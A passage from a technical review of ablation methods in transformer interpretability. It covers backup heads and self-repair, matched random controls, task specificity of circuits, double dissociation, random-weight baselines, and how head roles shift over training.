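| GPT-2-large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The five induction heads account for 3.6% to 63.7% of the gain, and the whole community accounts for 86% to 108%. A figure above 100% means the ablated model predicted the copy worse than the first block.

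The result is clearest in GPT-2-medium, where the five induction heads look almost irrelevant, the community is a modest share of the model's heads, and both controls are at 2%. This doesn't prove self-repair, because Wang didn't measure whether other heads changed their outputs. Larger models may have more than five heads that copy, which would also fit Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads are not self-repaired.

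The controls are much less convincing in some of the other models. At Pythia-2.8B the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched control therefore had to include community heads, which made up 222 of its 443. Removing it destroyed 90.5% of the gain, so this control can't show that the community is special. Removing the size-matched control destroyed only 2.9%, which shows that removing 443 heads isn't enough in itself to stop copying. But its heads come from different layers, and with only 581 heads to choose from, any two of its random sets share about three quarters of their members.

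The GPT-Neo result provides no support, because removing random sets destroyed nearly as much of the gain as removing the community did. Wang treats this result as a caveat. In GPT-2-large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model had lost far more than its ability to copy.

In the GPT-2-small community, removing one head that attends to the previous token destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and removing the 24 other non-induction heads destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, almost five times the sum, so the previous-token head and the other 24 evidently cover for one another. The separate effects of removing the five induction heads and removing these 25 add up to 133.7%, but removing all 30 destroyed only 94.7%. That is what one would expect if the 25 heads supply information that the induction heads need, because removing either group would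 then disrupt the same mechanism.

### How to test for cover

Ablating one component at a time can't detect a perfect backup, so researchers should also ablate groups. Good candidates are heads with the same attention pattern, heads in the same layer, or communities like Wang's. Researchers should repeat the tests for each trained model, because redundancy can differ even between training runs. In one of Ye's sorting models, removing high-gradient components individually slightly raised accuracy on average, but removing them together lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, removing them individually lowered accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points, and removing them together lowered it by only 14.

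Plotting the score against the number of components removed gives more information than scoring a single group. The score rises steadily if the components are equally important and independent, but stays flat and then jumps if they are redundant. The plot should include random sets of the same sizes for comparison. The order of removal also matters, because ranking heads by their individual scores puts perfectly redundant heads at the bottom. Rescoring the remaining heads after each removal solves this. If heads A and B are redundant with each other, B's score jumps to 1 once A is removed. However, rescoring takes 10,440 runs for 144 heads.

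*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes a method that needs less computation. The method removes a known group of heads once, measures every other head's effect again, and ranks those heads by how much their effects have grown. On IOI, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the ranking used single ablations. The method needs a good starting group, and it was less successful in a broader set of 12 tests, where the average rank correlation between growth and directly measured repair was only 0.12.

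Restoring components is a useful check on a group. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) built groups by adding heads until their removal gave a chosen target class a probability above 0.5, then dropped any heads that weren't needed. In the 50 groups with two or more heads, removing one head was never enough, but the method guarantees this because it stops at one head if one is enough. The restoration results are more informative. The median model answered 4 of 15 items correctly with the group removed, 5.5 with the most helpful of the tested heads restored, and 8 with the whole group restored.

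Researchers should report direct effects beside total effects, in the same unit. For a score in nats, the direct effect comes from recomputing the loss with the component ablated and all the others held at their intact outputs. If the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, later components are offsetting the removal. Researchers should also report effects in logits, which reveal redundancy that is hidden where the loss flattens. In the example with two confident heads, each has a direct effect of 10 logits and an ablation score near zero. Direct effects can't replace group ablation, however. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing.

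### Is a covered component unimportant?

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a high direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. One could call it irrelevant because its low ablation score correctly predicts what happens without it. An engineer could prune such a head, if it were the only one removed, without hurting performance. The low score may also describe the intact model well. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons always subtract 0.7 in response, its net contribution is 0.3, and the direct effect is misleading. If Ahmad and colleagues are right about counterweights, this is common.

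The ablation score is arguably most misleading for the name-movers. They contribute much of the right name's lead in the intact model, but removing them reduces that lead by only 11%, because the backups increase their contribution only when the name-movers are missing. McGrath and colleagues add that more important components may be more likely to have backups, in which case a single ablation score would be least reliable for the components that matter most.

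Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank highest even if ablation greatly underestimates their importance. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

The intact run can help show whether a head's low score is accurate. If later components were already cancelling the head's contribution, the score fairly measures what the head added. If they contributed little until the head was removed, the head was producing the effect and the score understates its role. Even for pruning, single-head scores soon become unreliable, because removing one head may make another indispensable.

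## Checking whether the score shows function or damage

A component can get a high ablation score because it does the job under test, or because removing it breaks something that every job needs. Removing the first layer of a language model causes this second, general kind of damage. According to *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), it can push perplexity above 10,000, equivalent to a loss above 9.2 nats. A researcher who tested such a model only on arithmetic would find that the first layer matters enormously for arithmetic, and one who tested it only on French would find the same for French. Both results would be correct, but neither would show that the layer does arithmetic or French.

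Replacing a component's output with an optimal constant removes most of the spoofing, but if the component supplies information that all tasks use, deleting that information still harms all of them. To tell function from damage, researchers have to compare the score with other measurements, such as the effect of removing other components or the effect of the same ablation on other tasks.

### Matched random controls

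A matched random control measures how much harm comes from removing that amount of network, whichever part it comes from. The researcher ablates randomly chosen components equal to the target in number, size, layer or norm, and calculates

excess score = target's score − average score of the random controls

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* looks for signs of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage, in small language models with some of their weights set to zero. In one test on Gemma-3-1B, zeroing the matrices that compute the attention keys in the first 13 layers reduced the average length of the model's answers from 27.4 to 2.9. When the same number of weights were zeroed at random, the average over three draws was 27.3.

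The number of missing weights therefore doesn't explain the collapse. But the random control was weak. The key matrices contain 3.8 million weights, about 0.4% of the model, and scattering that many zeros at random leaves each matrix almost intact, whereas the targeted lesion zeroed 13 matrices completely. With every key at zero, all attention scores are equal, so the heads in half of the model's 26 layers average equally over all unmasked positions, which would hurt almost any task. Zeroing 13 other matrices of the same shape, such as the value matrices in the same layers, would be a fairer comparison.

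The result also depends on what the researcher measures. An automatic scorer found at least one sign of aphasia in 80% of the answers after the researchers removed the key matrices and in 83% after random removal. When they zeroed only 75% of the key weights, the figures were 70% and 80%, so the targeted lesion apparently did less harm than its control. With 20 prompts, that gap is about two answers and could easily be noise. If such a gap holds up on more prompts, the target may be less important to the model than a typical part of the same size, or scattered removal may disturb more of the network.

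Researchers can match a control lesion by how much it disturbs the model instead of how many weights it affects. In two models, the aphasia researchers paired 96 MLP lesions with attention lesions in the same layer that changed the next-token predictions by nearly the same amount, measured by KL divergence. They compared the rates of 21 symptoms and found a median distance of 28.3 percentage points between the two sets of rates. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of lesion cause different kinds of harm, not just different amounts.

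The method is good, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because each set of rates came from 20 prompts. Across all the lesioned models, 43% of answers contained repetition loops and 39% were off-topic. If answers were independent, sampling noise in those two rates alone would put two lesions with the same true rates about 22 points apart. The better evidence comes from 360 comparisons matched by model, layer and share of weights removed. Attention and MLP lesions differed by an average of 3.7 points in these comparisons, which was statistically reliable.

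### How many random controls to draw

A single random control can mislead. In Xu's experiment, the target heads scored 1.2 times as high as one control set and 2.4 times as high as the other. Researchers who used only one control set could conclude that the target heads were ordinary or unusually important, depending on which set they drew.

With B random controls, a simple test gives

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the target)/(B + 1)

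With B random controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out for comparisons with random networks. The minimum is 0.25 with three controls, 0.17 with five (the number Wang used for communities of heads), and just under 0.05 with twenty. But the test doesn't account for the size of the gap between the target and the controls. In the key-matrix experiment, the three random draws had a standard deviation of 1.0 and the target was 24.4 from their average, so more draws would hardly change the conclusion.

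Ablation tests need many more random groups as controls when the gap between those groups and the chosen heads is small. In the larger run of Huang's test, 27% of random groups matched the chosen heads. If Huang had drawn only three random groups, there would have been a 39% chance that none matched, which would have made the chosen heads look specific to copying.

Beating many controls still doesn't prove function. Most components chosen at random do little, and researchers usually choose their target because it scored well. A component that every task depends on will beat almost any random control on almost any task.

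### Unrelated tasks

The researcher also has to test the ablation on a task that shouldn't depend on the component, to rule out that every task needs it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* shows how much this check can change the interpretation of a result. The paper searched for groups of attention heads whose removal would make a model's story or recipe read like the speech of someone with a particular type of aphasia, as judged by a classifier trained on patients' transcripts. Speakers with Broca's aphasia produce short, broken phrases, whereas those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, across 11 models.

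These look like heads for grammar and heads for meaning only on the prompt used in the search. On other prompts, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. They did still cause general harm. The lesioned models' median score on short questions was less than half that of the same models intact, and the log-probability of the right answer on two MMLU subjects fell by a median of 0.89 nats. The Broca and Wernicke lesions of the same model also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller group.

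The search accepted any group of heads whose ablation pushed one answer over the classifier's threshold, so it probably found ways to damage the model that happened to look like Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia on that prompt. A random control group of the same size wouldn't have revealed this, because ablating random heads would rarely produce the right kind of broken answer.

The intact model must also perform well above chance on the unrelated task. Otherwise, ablation can't lower that score much, and every component will look specific to the task being studied.

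### Consistency, necessity and specificity across six tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used random controls and unrelated tasks on a larger scale. The researchers tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard science questions. They estimated every component's effect for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of those prompts. They then ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

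The researchers used two gradient-based estimates, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a component's output between the original prompt and an edited one by the average gradient along the path between the two prompts. RelP takes a similar product but changes the rules for computing the gradient. They ran both methods twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with single MLP neurons.

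Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The other two measures are

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit)/intact accuracy

specificity gap = drop on a task without its own circuit − average drop on that task without another task's circuit

The control is a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same size and mix of component types. A necessity of 0.5 means that removing the circuit lowers accuracy more than removing the control does, by an amount equal to half of the intact accuracy. A specificity gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit reduces performance on that task no more than removing another task's circuit does.

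The table shows median consistency and average values for the other measures, with the specificity gap in percentage points.

| Circuits | Consistency | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
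| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse was true of neuron circuits. Both findings also held under mean ablation. Accuracy drops under mean ablation correlated with those under the original method at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

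The EAP-IG circuits are the clearest example of a target whose removal does more harm than removing a random control, but not specifically to its own task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the control did, by an average of 56% of the intact accuracy. Removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm, because the circuits overlap. Two different tasks' circuits shared on average 56% of their combined components, and most of the shared components were MLP blocks.

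The necessity figure for these circuits is probably too high, though. The addition circuit contained 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. That leaves too few blocks outside the circuit for a control with the same mix of components, so the controls must have contained fewer MLP blocks than the circuits. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks is bound to ruin its performance. The RelP circuits in the two Gemma models leave enough blocks for a proper match, and their average necessity was 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for EAP-IG. The two methods choose different components, so the controls may not explain the whole difference.

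The lack of specificity is also less general than the averages suggest. If every circuit contains nearly all the MLP blocks, removing any circuit will ruin every task, whatever the attention heads do. The RelP circuits, which contain fewer blocks, had specificity gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points in the Gemma models, but close to zero in the other three. The researchers also tested removing the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. For most tasks, this had little effect or harmed other tasks just as much, but removing the components unique to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

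Matched controls are easy to find for neurons because the models have hundreds of thousands of them, but the circuits vary greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for colour questions had about 6,900 neurons, while the other five circuits averaged about 1,200. Some of the specificity gap on colour questions may therefore come from removing more neurons. This effect should partly cancel out over all six tasks, since every circuit also serves as a comparison for the other five.

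Consistency across prompts was a poor guide to necessity, since removing the neurons shared across IOI prompts left accuracy on IOI unchanged. A related test on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, with few active at once. Removing the 256 features shared across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top 10% of features for each prompt lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick the name vary from prompt to prompt.

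### Is a component that every task needs doing a job?

A component can fail the specificity test and still have an identifiable function. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads put 76% of its attention from the last position on the beginning-of-text token. Another attended to the tokens most relevant to each task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in IOI prompts. In both cases, that was a larger share than in at least 97% of the model's heads. Removing this second head may harm every task because it does a general job, fetching relevant tokens for later layers, but attention weights alone don't prove that it does this.

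Overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore hard to interpret. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2-medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* argues that the shared components might instead be needed for every task. Testing the shared heads on a third task that shouldn't use the algorithm would help decide between these explanations, since heads that matter equally for that task are probably general-purpose.

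### Double dissociation and graded removal

If removing component X harms task A more than task B, the reason may be that A is easier to disrupt, not that X is specific to A. To check for this, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to X harms A more than B and damage to a second component, Y, harms B more than A. A difference in how easily the tasks are disrupted can't by itself explain both results.

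The neuron circuits come close to passing this test. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own EAP-IG neuron circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72% of accuracy on the colour and science tasks. Removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31% on average. Most of the tasks therefore lost more accuracy when their own circuit was removed, but removing another task's circuit still lowered accuracy considerably.

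A double dissociation doesn't prove that the two tasks use separate parts. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, showed that graded damage to a small neural network can produce crossed deficits without separate modules, as *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* recounts. This could happen, for example, if both tasks depend on the same resource but removing it affects them differently. Suppose removing 20% of it raises the loss by 0.4 nats on task A and 0.1 on task B, while removing 60% raises it by 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B. If lesion X removes 20% of the resource and lesion Y removes 60%, X harms A more than B, and Y harms B more than A.

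Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a similar crossover in their pruning results, with heads mattering more for simple stories and MLP neurons more for IOI. The best-known IOI circuit in GPT-2-small consists of attention heads, so it would be wrong to infer that heads specialize in stories and neurons in names.

Removing each target in steps can expose this kind of false dissociation. In the invented example, a researcher who tested X and Y at several sizes would see both produce the same pair of curves. Recording the loss on ordinary text at each step also helps. If removing a target ruins one task while barely changing the loss on ordinary text, that target is a better candidate for a specific function than one whose removal ruins both together.

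Testing only one level of removal can also make a component look irrelevant. The aphasia researchers removed weights from several layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at once. When they zeroed 25% of the weights in the gate matrices, which are part of the MLP blocks, 41% of answers fell into repetition loops. Zeroing 25% of the weights in the key matrices caused loops in only 2% of answers, and these matrices seemed not to matter until the researchers zeroed 75%. However, the same percentage removes far more weights from the gate matrices than from the key matrices. In the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B, the gate matrices have 27 times as many weights. Researchers should therefore compare the effects of removal at equal damage to performance on ordinary text as well as at equal percentages.

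### Random and scrambled weights

Some results would appear even in a network that has learned nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem, and proposes running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights.

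One demonstration used a BERT language model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted whether it was positive with better than trivial accuracy. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's result can survive because random layers still pass on information about the words. Results from the trained network therefore need to be better than those from a random network, as well as better than chance.

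A fully random network is a weak baseline for a plain ablation score because it has no learned predictions to lose. In Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, the variance of the random logits raised the loss by 0.61 nats at the start of training. If a component supplied a quarter of that variance independently of the rest, removing it would lower the loss by about 0.15 nats, or leave it roughly unchanged if normalisation restored the scale, so its score would be negative or close to zero. A score of 1 nat in the trained model therefore shows that the component matters because of training, but the first layer would pass this test as easily as a specialised head.

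Random weights are more useful for checking how researchers interpret the scores. Any ranking has a top five, and a person who looks at the attention patterns of those five heads will often see something to name. If the same steps produce an equally convincing explanation in a random network, the explanation is not evidence of function. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran a similar check on circuit-finding algorithms in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used "reset" networks with scrambled weights, where a good algorithm should not find a circuit that does the task.

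Comparisons that keep more of the original network are a harder test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests resetting one block while leaving the others trained, randomly rotating the activations at one layer, or using a partly trained checkpoint. If a result disappears in these comparisons, it depends on something more specific than training in general.

### Restoring the function can mislead too

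The case for function looks much stronger if removing a component destroys an ability and putting something back restores it, but this depends on what counts as restoring the ability. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, the researchers tried to reverse their 54 successful lesions. For each type of aphasia, they took the model's average activations while reading patients' transcripts and subtracted its average while reading healthy speakers' transcripts. They then removed the resulting direction from the lesioned model's residual stream after every layer. They counted a lesion as undone if the answer no longer matched the intended type of aphasia.

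Removing the matching direction undid 53 of the 54 lesions. As a control, the researchers removed three random directions, one at a time, and these undid 51, 50 and 50. In a smaller test on nine lesions from a different search, the matching direction undid all nine, and at least one random direction undid eight. Without this control, the result would have looked like strong evidence that the lesions worked through an "aphasia direction".

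After the researchers removed the matching direction, the classifier labelled 52 of the 53 "undone" answers as garbled machine output. These answers passed the researchers' test because a garbled answer no longer resembles Broca's aphasia. The researchers also tried adding directions to the residual stream at various layers and strengths. They made 7,128 attempts in total to reverse a lesion, and none reproduced the intact model's answer.

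There was a small difference under a stricter criterion. Pushing the model away from the matching direction produced a fluent answer that the classifier labeled healthy in 9.7% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for pushes of the same size in random directions. The direction may therefore have some specific effect, but most attempts failed to repair the model.

The same problem arises when researchers restore the heads themselves. Restoring a single head's normal output while the model read the prompt undid the lesion for a median of 83% of the heads in a group. Yet the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as garbled and only 13% as healthy. Loss on a fixed text gives a better measure:

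share restored = (ablated loss − restored loss)/(ablated loss − baseline loss)

This share is 1 if the loss returns to its baseline and negative if the intervention makes predictions worse, so an intervention that garbles the output isn't counted as a repair. The comparison still needs random restorations of the same size, because an intervention can also lower the loss merely by making an overconfident damaged model less confident.

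## Scores in a model that has not yet learned the behaviour

If a model has not yet learned to use some piece of information, ablating that information from a component doesn't change the model's predictions. The component therefore scores near zero, even if it becomes important later in training. Psychologists call this a floor effect, which also occurs when a test is so hard that everyone fails it and the scores can't be used to tell who is better.

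Suppose using some information lowers the model's loss on a text by g nats. If an ablation removes only that information, and the model then predicts as well as it can without it, the score is at most g. Before the model has learned to use the information, g is zero. This is the headroom argument applied to one ability instead of the whole loss. Spoofing can still push the score above g, and so can removing other information that the model needs for the prompts. A component can therefore score high on a task that the model can't do, but such a score isn't evidence that the component does the task.

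### A task with a visible plateau

In natural text, g is hard to measure because a model learns many skills at once. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) built an artificial task in which g is easy to calculate throughout training. Each prompt contains a six-character base string followed by a two-character selector, and the model has to produce a four-character target. Every base string has K possible targets, and the selector determines which one is correct.

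A model that uses the base string but ignores the selector can do no better than give each of the K targets a probability of 1/K. Its loss is then ln K, which is 2.30 nats for K = 10 and 3.00 nats for K = 20. (These losses are per answer, not per token.) A model that also uses the selector can reach a loss of zero. The value of the selector to the model is therefore

g = ln K − current loss

Sahasrabudhe trained a transformer with four layers of four heads each. Its loss fell to about ln K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to several thousand, and then dropped sharply to almost zero. For K from 3 to 36, the plateau loss averaged 1.01 times ln K, so g was zero during the plateau. The plateau's length depended on the number of training examples, not on K. With 10,000 examples the drop came after about 1,600 steps for every K tested, and with 20,000 it came after about 3,950. A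 two-layer linear network was still on the plateau after 30,000 steps, so no ablation of that network could have shown that it used the selector.

### One head before, during and after the transition

Sahasrabudhe zeroed each of the 16 heads in turn at three points in training. Head L0H3, in the first layer, had the highest score every time. The table compares its score with the second-highest, in nats per answer.

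| Point in training | K = 10: L0H3 | K = 10: runner-up | K = 20: L0H3 | K = 20: runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| During the transition | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1.72 | 1.07 |
| After the transition | 3.65 | 3.37 | 3.69 | 3.61 |

The right head already stood out in the early ranking, but its score then was only about 1/75 of its score during the transition. A cutoff of, say, 0.05 nats would have excluded every head in the model.

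These results don't show that early rankings are generally reliable. L0H3 led by only 0.007 nats before the transition, and Sahasrabudhe gives no error bars for these scores. If the four first-layer heads always take the top four places, the same head has a one-in-four chance of coming first at two checkpoints by luck. The runs at the two values of K are not independent tests, because they used the same random seed and so probably started from the same weights. The ranking was less stable below first place. At K = 10, L0H1 ranked second before the transition but had the lowest score of the four first-layer heads during it.

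The tiny early scores also fail to reflect work that the heads were already doing. On the plateau, the model uses the base string to narrow 10,000 possible targets to ten, which lowers the loss by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Only attention can carry the base string to the position where the model produces its answer, yet removing any single head raised the loss by at most 0.022 nats. If the first checkpoint was on the plateau, several heads must have been carrying the base string at once. In that case, the scores at that checkpoint were low both because the model wasn't using the selector and because the remaining heads could still carry the base string when one was removed.

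### Dependence on the selector came first

Sahasrabudhe also shuffled the selectors among the examples in a batch and measured how far the loss rose. This rise, the shuffle gap, is like an ablation score for part of the input instead of part of the network. On average it passed 0.1 nats about halfway through the waiting time, which ends when the loss falls below half of ln K. The model had therefore begun to use the selector well before the loss fell that far.

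Some of this lead was guaranteed by the definitions. A shuffled selector says nothing about which target is right, so the average loss with shuffled selectors can't be lower than ln K. It follows that

shuffle gap ≥ ln K − current loss

Once the loss is 0.1 nats below the plateau, the gap must be at least 0.1. At K = 10, the loss must then fall another 1.05 nats before the waiting time ends. It is unclear how much of the lead this explains. The paper's example for K = 20 doesn't help, because the loss drops at step 8,700 there but at step 3,200 or 3,950 in the paper's other results for the same K.

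Halfway through the waiting time, the model got 15.4% of answers right at K = 10 and 8.3% at K = 20, whereas a model that ignored the selector would have got 10% and 5%. This is further evidence that the selector was already having a small useful effect, although none of 200 sampled base strings had reached 80% accuracy. Shuffling the relevant part of the input takes little compute and is a useful check alongside any early ablation, because it can show that the model has begun to use the information even if researchers haven't yet found the components responsible.

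### Why the final score is larger than ln K

If removing L0H3 deleted only the selector, and the model still made reasonable predictions without it, the loss would return to the plateau. The final scores would then be at most 2.30 and 3.00 nats. The actual scores are 1.35 and 0.69 nats above these limits, so they must include something besides the effect of deleting the selector.

According to Sahasrabudhe, the first-layer heads all become critical because they read the input tokens, which include the base string. Each scores at least 3.1 nats after the transition. Sahasrabudhe also cautions that zero ablation gives later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, and that replacing a component's output with its mean would be more faithful. Confident wrong answers probably also increase the loss.

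The same problem weakens the paper's claim that L0H3 is the first head to specialise in the selector. During the transition at K = 10, the other three first-layer heads scored between 1.27 and 1.30 nats, close to L0H3's 1.41. The evidence is stronger at K = 20, where L0H3's lead was 0.65 nats. A more direct test would replace the head's output with its average over all K selectors for the same base string, which would remove information about the selector but keep information about the base string.

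### Patching later attention patterns into an earlier model

Luck partly determines when a language model gains an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used checkpoints from ten training runs per size, each with a different random seed. They counted an ability as present once the model's top guess on a test prompt was the right token.

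Models of the same size learned to repeat a string at very different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, while all 20 models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Indirect object identification was often missing from most runs at about the size of GPT-2-small. Two models can therefore have the same architecture and number of training tokens, yet only one may have the behaviour that an ablation is supposed to test. A low score in the other model would not be evidence of how that kind of head works.

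Baherwani and colleagues then asked what the model lacked just before the ability appeared. They recorded one head's attention pattern in the first checkpoint that solved the prompt. They then ran the preceding checkpoint on the same prompt, forced that head to use the later pattern, and measured the change in the probability of the right token. After doing this for every head, they simultaneously patched in the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer heads recovered less.

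This experiment patches a later version of a component into the earlier model to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs the component as it currently works. A head could score zero under ablation at the earlier checkpoint and still rank first under patching, because its current pattern is useless and the model lacks its later one. The result is good evidence that the rest of the model was nearly ready to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the 16 heads were already contributing.

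The result is also limited because most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, apart, so the earlier model was already close to acquiring the ability. The researchers chose the heads on the same prompt that they used to measure the recovery, which tends to exaggerate it. When they repeated the selection on other prompts for the copying task in Pythia-410M, two prompts shared an average of 6 of their top 16 heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The choice of heads still depends heavily on the prompt, and in one run only two heads were shared.

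### Attention sinks among the top heads

Many of the heads that ranked highest in the patching test, especially at early checkpoints, were attention sinks, which attend to the first token from every position. Baherwani and colleagues had to filter these out to find the heads with recognisable patterns, such as attending to the previous token or to the token to be copied.

Baherwani and colleagues discarded a head if its attention to the first token increased at every position between the two checkpoints. They found that a simpler filter, discarding any head that gives the first token its largest weight at every position, missed heads that were still turning into sinks.

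The sink pattern likely helps an early model by silencing the head, though the paper doesn't settle this. The first token usually carries little information about the rest of the text, so a head that attends only to it produces nearly the same output at every position. If the head was previously adding noise, the sink pattern would improve predictions. If so, some of the top-ranked heads were doing harm at the earlier checkpoint, and ablating them there would give a negative score. Patching in a sink pattern would then be closer to removing a head than to giving it a new function. Researchers who rank heads at an early checkpoint should therefore look at the attention patterns of the leading heads before calling those heads the origin of an ability.

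### Heads whose roles change

The heads responsible for a behaviour can change even after a model has learned it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* followed heads through training with more than 50,000 ablations. In small models without MLP blocks, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, measured by the token-loss difference, from the start of the transition in which those heads form until the end of training.

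The researchers are nonetheless more confident about the period around the transition than about later training, because the mechanism could change while the overall measure stays constant. To see whether a head was responsible for the transition, they compared the changes in loss caused by the transition, token by token, with those caused by removing the head. In a six-layer model, removing one head had an effect similar to reversing the transition, although the head was not an induction head and developed only in the second half of training.

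A head can also lose a role during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers on an in-context learning task and cut the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output. At the end of training, the cut lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, the same connection had helped lower the loss, perhaps through simple associations between tokens. The first-layer heads could still be essential at the end of training, because the cut left their effect on the second layer intact.

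Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found what looks like a handover between two heads in Pythia-14M. They studied ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each of 504 sentence pairs, they measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the noun in the two sentences. They compared these distances with human ratings of how related the two meanings are, using R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain. In the layer they studied, R² was close to its final value of 0.15 after 1.4% of training.

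Two heads in that layer, (3,1) and (3,2), attended strongly to the word that settled the meaning. Rivière and Trott disabled them at each checkpoint by setting their query and key matrices to zero, which spreads their attention evenly. Disabling (3,1) did more harm early in training, and disabling (3,2) did more harm later, a shift they call "passing the baton". Across training, disabling these heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than disabling two other heads in the same layer.

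However, the two heads may not have performed the same function. In the original sentences, the helpful word always comes immediately before the noun, so a head that finds the relevant modifier can't be distinguished from one that attends to the previous word. When Rivière and Trott inserted words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", (3,1) still attended to "friendly", while (3,2) attended mainly to the word just before the noun. The model may therefore have replaced one method with another.

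Rivière and Trott also reset the two matrices to their values after the first training step, which measures what later training has added to the head's attention. This had a larger effect on R², about 0.05. But at the very first checkpoints this reset must give a score near zero, because the weights have hardly moved. In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads instead of 24, ablation effects were about 30 times smaller than in Pythia-14M, and by the last layer ablating the targets did no more harm than ablating the controls. Rivière and Trott attribute this to overlap between heads. None of these figures can be converted into nats, because R² measures agreement with human ratings.

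### Stable algorithms with changing parts

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports similar changes over the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, a much longer period. In Pythia-160M, head (4,6) began to act as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, (5,9), raised the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role towards the end of training, just as head (11,0) took it on. The model's performance stayed roughly constant throughout.

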